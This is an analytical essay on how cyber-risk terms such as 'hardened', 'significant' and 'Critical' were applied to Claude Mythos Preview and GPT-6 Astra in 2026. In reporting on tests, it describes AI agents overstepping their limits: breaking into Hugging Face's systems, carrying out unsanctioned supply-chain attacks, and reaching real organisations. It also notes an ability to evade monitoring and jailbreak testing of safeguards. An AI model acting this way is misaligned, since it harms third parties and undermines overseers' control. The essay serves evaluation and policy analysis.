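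Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out that the order also gives no role to CAISI, the government's own AI testing office, although CAISI had tested models since the previous administration. The agencies do have to consult the Commerce Department through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House presented the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies in early August, and that those at the meeting agreed to it. Sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August said the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art", a phrase that the Forum wanted to define for the security of targets.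 The framework also excludes open models, so it will not produce a rating for the downloadable models that Microsoft counts as part of an attacker's baseline.

The White House does not plan to publish the text. It also did not let the companies scan or photograph it, so they are essentially working from memory, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September. If two companies remember a definition differently, they cannot check it against the text.

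The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers could train their models on published test exercises, and a detailed account of what the best models can do might help attackers. Officials could still say what kind of attacker, task, target and baseline the threshold assumes, while keeping the exercises classified.

### Who should write the terms, and when

Companies that define the terms used to assess their own products have a conflict of interest. On Anthropic's evidence, the incident that took its newest public model off the market for 18 days would rate at or near the bottom of its draft scale. The Forum's members could likewise agree on a definition of "significant" that lies just above what their current models do. This conflict does not make the scale or such a definition wrong, and the companies know more than most outsiders about how their models behave, but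 it is a reason to have someone else check the scores.

Iris Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes, because it both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. She recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and rely on government sponsors rather than developers for money. Those sponsors include the Department of Defense, which contains the NSA, so the centres would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they checked.

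Others think it is too early for a standard. Semafor's *View*, an opinion piece about the secrecy of the White House framework, suggests the government is not hiding much because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". It compares AI with the aircraft of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and engineering, and doubts that anyone can certify a model as safe.

A standard written too early could also measure the wrong thing. If developers had agreed at the time of RAND's trial to define uplift as how much a chatbot's advice helps a person, the definition would soon have failed to cover agents that could solve the same challenges almost by themselves.

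That is a good reason to give every definition a review date, but a weaker reason to wait, because governments will act without a standard if they are worried enough, as the Commerce Department did in June. Defining a term is also a much smaller step than certifying a model as safe.

Developers could agree now on a date for the baseline, or on which security controls make a network "hardened", because neither requires them to predict how criminals will use AI. A figure for "significant" uplift is much harder to justify, because it depends on the number of attackers and the damage each one does, and Murray and colleagues' estimators disagreed widely about these.

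## Models judged in several vocabularies in 2026

Agreeing on what "hardened" or "significant" means is worth the effort only if the lack of an agreed meaning changes what people decide. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both from 2026, offer a test of this because several organisations judged each model in different terms.

### Three accounts of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic wrote in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the document in which it published its own tests of the model, that a large increase in capabilities had led it not to release the model generally. It instead gave a limited set of partners access for defensive work.

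According to *Overview*, part of an unofficial summary of the card, cyber capability led to this decision, which Anthropic's scaling policy did not require. Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of attempts on Anthropic's browser exploitation test, compared with 15.2% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 3*, from the same summary, adds that the model needed little human steering to find and exploit zero-days in real software.

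One of AISI's own tests was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

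On 15 April, two UK ministers reported in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They added that the abilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, compared with an earlier figure of eight.

| | Anthropic | AISI, April | Ministers |
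|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The model, with little steering | The model, told to attack | Criminals who lack rare expertise |
| Task | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws | A 32-step attack, and separate exercises | Finding and exploiting flaws |
| Target | Real software | A simulated network without defenders | Companies of every size |
| Compared with | Earlier models | Earlier models | Earlier models |
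| Amount | "Large increase" | 3 of 10 attempts | "Substantially more capable" |
| What followed | No general release | Advice on basic security | Advice on basic security |

None of these comparisons measures uplift, because none includes an attacker working without AI. The ministers came closest to claiming uplift when they wrote that AI could now do work that used to require rare skills, but they did not estimate how many more attacks would succeed.

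A reader of one account could not work out the others. Anthropic's decision shows that the company thought the model unusually dangerous, but not how the model would perform on AISI's network. Nor could a reader infer a release decision from AISI's result, because OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which also finished the network in 3 of 10 attempts.

The ministers' phrase "substantially more capable" is a fair summary of AISI's result. However, they did not tell business leaders in the letter that the simulated network had no active defenders, or that AISI "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. They also did not mention that Anthropic had restricted access to the model, which kept it from most of the criminals they were warning about.

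They also gave a figure for the pace of progress without specifying what was doubling. AISI's doubling times, including the 4.7 months it published in May, are for the length of task a model can complete. This omission matters more than the rounding, since a model that can complete tasks twice as long won't necessarily do twice as much damage.

Some press coverage changed AISI's result in the opposite direction. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that AISI had found the model "can't reliably" carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. AISI had not tested the model on such networks, so it had no result either way. A company with good security could conclude from the letter that it was in new danger and from the article that it was fairly safe, although both were based on the same test.

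### One name for two versions

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per version, a gap of three or more successes would appear in about a quarter of comparisons even if both versions had a true success rate of 45%. But the newer version also finished a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Together, the results make a real improvement much more likely.

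This change confused the comparison with GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's finding that the two models performed at a similar level. On the 32-step attack, that was true of the Mythos version AISI tested in April, but the newer version succeeded twice as often as GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explained that people who thought the two models were close had often relied on tests of an early version of Mythos, and that Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger one. Many of the tests were also nearly too easy for both models, which hid the difference between them.

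People who disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was "overhyped" were therefore partly discussing different models. A version number beside each result would have helped them, but a shared definition of "significant" would not have.

### Why Anthropic and the ministers acted

Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold for the model to cross, so wording cannot explain the decision to restrict the model. The company's test results are a better explanation. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the model's skill at writing exploits as a primary reason for the limited release in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. They were most worried that it could combine several small weaknesses into a complete attack.

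Commercial motives may have played some part. Offering a model only to selected partners attracts attention and gives those partners a reason to value the relationship. But Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone else, so the publicity alone doesn't convince me that marketing drove the decision.

The lack of a published threshold mattered more afterwards, because outsiders could not know when Anthropic would restrict the next model. In September, three months after the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic was still describing cyber capability by comparison with its earlier models. It called Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 its strongest models so far, but readers could not tell from this ranking whether either had passed a level at which the company would restrict it.

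The ministers' wording probably had little effect on their advice to businesses. Kendall and Jarvis recommended the same measures as for ordinary cyber threats, including Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections. AISI also recommended the scheme. AISI's result, success against a weakly defended network, is a good argument for basic protections, so the ministers could have included all of AISI's caveats in their letter and still given the same advice.

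Politics is a more likely explanation for the confident tone. The ministers also used the letter to promote a cyber security bill then before Parliament, and described AISI as the most advanced body of its kind in any government, so they had a reason to make the finding sound alarming and authoritative. The tone would be a problem for a reader who used the letter for something other than its advice, such as an insurer trying to estimate losses.

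### A precautionary High for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had prepared for stronger models well before Mythos Preview. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported in December 2025 that scores on one set of hacking exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI's Fouad Matin was most worried about models that could work for long periods, although he thought any defended environment would catch their brute-force attacks "pretty easily".

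In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High for cyber capability as a precaution. The company had not established that the model met the threshold, but it applied the safeguards that High requires. In March it extended the approach to GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*.

Some coverage did not distinguish between treating a model as High and finding that it is High. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* described the rating as a milestone in "cyber defense capabilities". Readers could have mistaken a warning about misuse for a sign of good security.

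OpenAI's rule for uncertain cases best explains this decision. Under a rule that required proof, the same evidence would not have led to a High rating or the safeguards that come with it. OpenAI also had less commercial reason to avoid a High rating than a Critical one, because it can sell a High model once safeguards are in place.

### GPT-6 Astra from "cannot rule out" to Critical

With Astra, OpenAI began from the same kind of uncertainty and then claimed more. The table follows its public statements.

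| Date in 2026 | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | "Preliminary evidence" that Astra may be Critical | Explained why it was slowing development |
| 28 August | No new finding | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Astra "meets" the Critical threshold | Announced restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities |
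| 3 September | Astra is Critical | Began the release |

Immediately after the first announcement, OpenAI isolated its testing environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the model's encryption and monitored all of Astra's work as an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* correctly reported that the company had not yet classified the model as Critical. But it described the threshold as requiring "little or no human guidance", when one route to it requires the model to act without any human intervention.

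OpenAI was also responding to an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both that incident and the early evidence on Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards, so the pauses cannot show how much effect the word "Critical" had by itself.

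By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

The expert-led tests are the most relevant to the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and told its experts to supervise without offering ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another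 12 hours. Astra also broke through an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

These results are strong evidence that Astra can attack some hardened software with very little help. It is less clear whether they meet every part of the threshold. The zero-day route to Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described two targets in its expert tests and did not say how many would be enough. Its public summary also replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy.

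### Hardened and fully hardened

OpenAI also commissioned Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target.

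Irregular graded the challenges by how hard it expected them to be, but Astra solved a larger share of the Hard ones (39%) than of the Medium ones (30%). The grades therefore do not measure difficulty for Astra very well, and its failure on seven challenges in the top grade is limited evidence of what it can't do.

OpenAI published Irregular's result in the same system card as its own finding that Astra is Critical. The two findings are compatible if "fully hardened" is a stricter standard than "hardened", but neither organisation defines its term precisely enough to check. The test set-ups also differed. Irregular switched off a major protection in one browser challenge, so the attack Astra found would not have been enough by itself against an ordinary user. In OpenAI's test, the model got past that kind of protection.

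This is the clearest case in which wording could have changed a decision. A company that read "hardened" as Irregular's "fully hardened" might have rated Astra High on Irregular's evidence, whereas OpenAI rated it Critical partly on the basis of its own tests. But the label would probably have affected the safeguards less than one might expect, because OpenAI had already introduced its strictest internal controls once it could not rule out Critical.

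The order of events supports the same conclusion. OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before it gave Astra the more serious label. That is reasonable if the new controls worked, but someone following only the labels would have expected restrictions to tighten in September, when some were easing.

### A Critical model on sale

In December 2025 Axios described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. Nine months later OpenAI declared a model Critical and began releasing it within two days. OpenAI's framework allows this if the company decides that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, so the label alone never ruled out a public release.

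The safeguards make the version an ordinary customer gets very different from the one OpenAI tested. When OpenAI asked Astra to write demonstration exploits, the model completed 2.4% of requests with default access and 92% with access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified defenders. An attacker with an ordinary account would get much less help than the Critical label suggests unless they could bypass the safeguards or take over a defender's account.

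In a set of cyber jailbreak tests OpenAI ran on those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI itself found new techniques for getting help with writing exploits, and added further protections in response.

New evidence is the best explanation for OpenAI's move from "cannot rule out" to Critical, since the company had results to support the label and the label made the release harder to justify. The decision to release is harder to assess. OpenAI delayed parts of the work for weeks, which counts against commercial pressure having simply prevailed. But its own leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, based on an internal report that is public only in summary. The company also had much to gain from that conclusion, since its *Safety overview* (2026) calls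 Astra the most capable model it has broadly deployed.

### What government testers published about Astra

OpenAI had promised in August to work with government agencies on testing Astra's capabilities. UK AISI tested the model before release, but the results in OpenAI's system card concern how easily people can monitor its reasoning. One result is a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This horizon is the length of mathematics problem that a model solves half the time without writing out its reasoning. It is not comparable with AISI's cyber horizons because those cover a different subject and use a different success rate.

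AISI found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would succeed. As of late October 2026, AISI had not listed an evaluation of Astra's cyber capability like those it published for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The public therefore cannot check OpenAI's Critical rating against a government finding.

On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software or services it relies on. By contrast, OpenAI had reported that in its own test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did.

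Better vocabulary would not resolve this disagreement, because both organisations were asking whether the model stays within its instructions and got different answers from different tests. AISI's result illustrates a warning that OpenAI had added to its system card on 9 September, that an absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

### The NCSC's forecast for 2027

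In May 2025 the NCSC judged that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks was "unlikely to 2027", a 25–35% chance. That forecast is largely consistent with the news that one model had taken over a simulated network and another had reached OpenAI's Critical level, when each result is compared with what the NCSC described.

| Test | Without human help | A whole attack | Well-defended target | Developed by an attacker |
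|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on AISI's 32-step network | Yes, once directed | From inside the network onwards | No | No |
| Astra in OpenAI's expert tests | Almost entirely | No, only finding and exploiting flaws | Hardened software in a laboratory | No |
| Astra in Irregular's tests | Yes | Yes, in practice scenarios | No success when fully hardened | No |

The last column matters most if the NCSC was forecasting what attackers would do. Its next sentence, about skilled attackers having to stay involved, suggests that it was. An attacker needs access to a capable model, a way around its safeguards, enough computing power and a way to avoid being caught. Irregular found almost no progress in avoiding detection. Astra succeeded at 52% of Irregular's evasion exercises and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%, even though Astra was much better at finding flaws.

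The test results should still change the forecast. Suppose an analyst initially put the chance of such an attack appearing before the deadline at 30%, and results like Astra's are three times as likely if one will appear as if one won't. The estimate would rise to 0.3 × 3 / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7), or about 56%, which British analysts call "likely". The factor of three is invented, but the example shows how "unlikely" could have been a sound judgement in May 2025 even if it was no longer accurate by September 2026.

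How soon attackers could get such a model also depends on open models, which can be downloaded and used without a company controlling access. According to AISI, leading open models in mid-2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open equivalent of the April version of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026, and an equivalent of Astra between January and April 2027. The gap might be wider for the hardest attacks, which AISI's exercises may not measure well.

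The ambiguity in "to 2027" therefore matters. If the forecast period ended when 2027 began, attackers had only four months after OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and a downloadable equivalent would probably arrive after the period ended. If the period includes 2027, they had sixteen months, and the equivalent might arrive most of a year before it ends.

The strongest evidence against the forecast would be an investigation showing that, in a real attack, criminals or a state gave an AI system a goal and the system broke into a well-defended organisation and achieved it without further human decisions. One such case would not refute an estimate of 25–35%, but several independent cases soon after the forecast would be hard to reconcile with it.

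Success in a test that starts outside the network and includes active defenders would be weaker but still useful evidence. A perfect score on another set of undefended exercises would add very little.

The summer's events did not fit the forecast well. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company without a criminal directing them. During AISI tests that began in late July, models again went beyond their instructions. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. AISI was running seven models on simulated networks, but some of the agents' actions reached real people and organisations.

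The Hugging Face break-in might count against the forecast if "development" covers any automated attack and the NCSC would call this one "advanced". It does not count if the word covers only attacks that a threat actor develops. That narrower reading seems more likely, because the NCSC's forecasts concerned states, criminals and other people who use AI.

Investigators may also struggle to establish that an attack was fully automated. The victim's records show what happened on its network, but not whether a person elsewhere approved each step. Investigators would probably need the attacker's instructions to the model or the developer's logs, and the developer would have no logs if the attacker ran a downloaded model.
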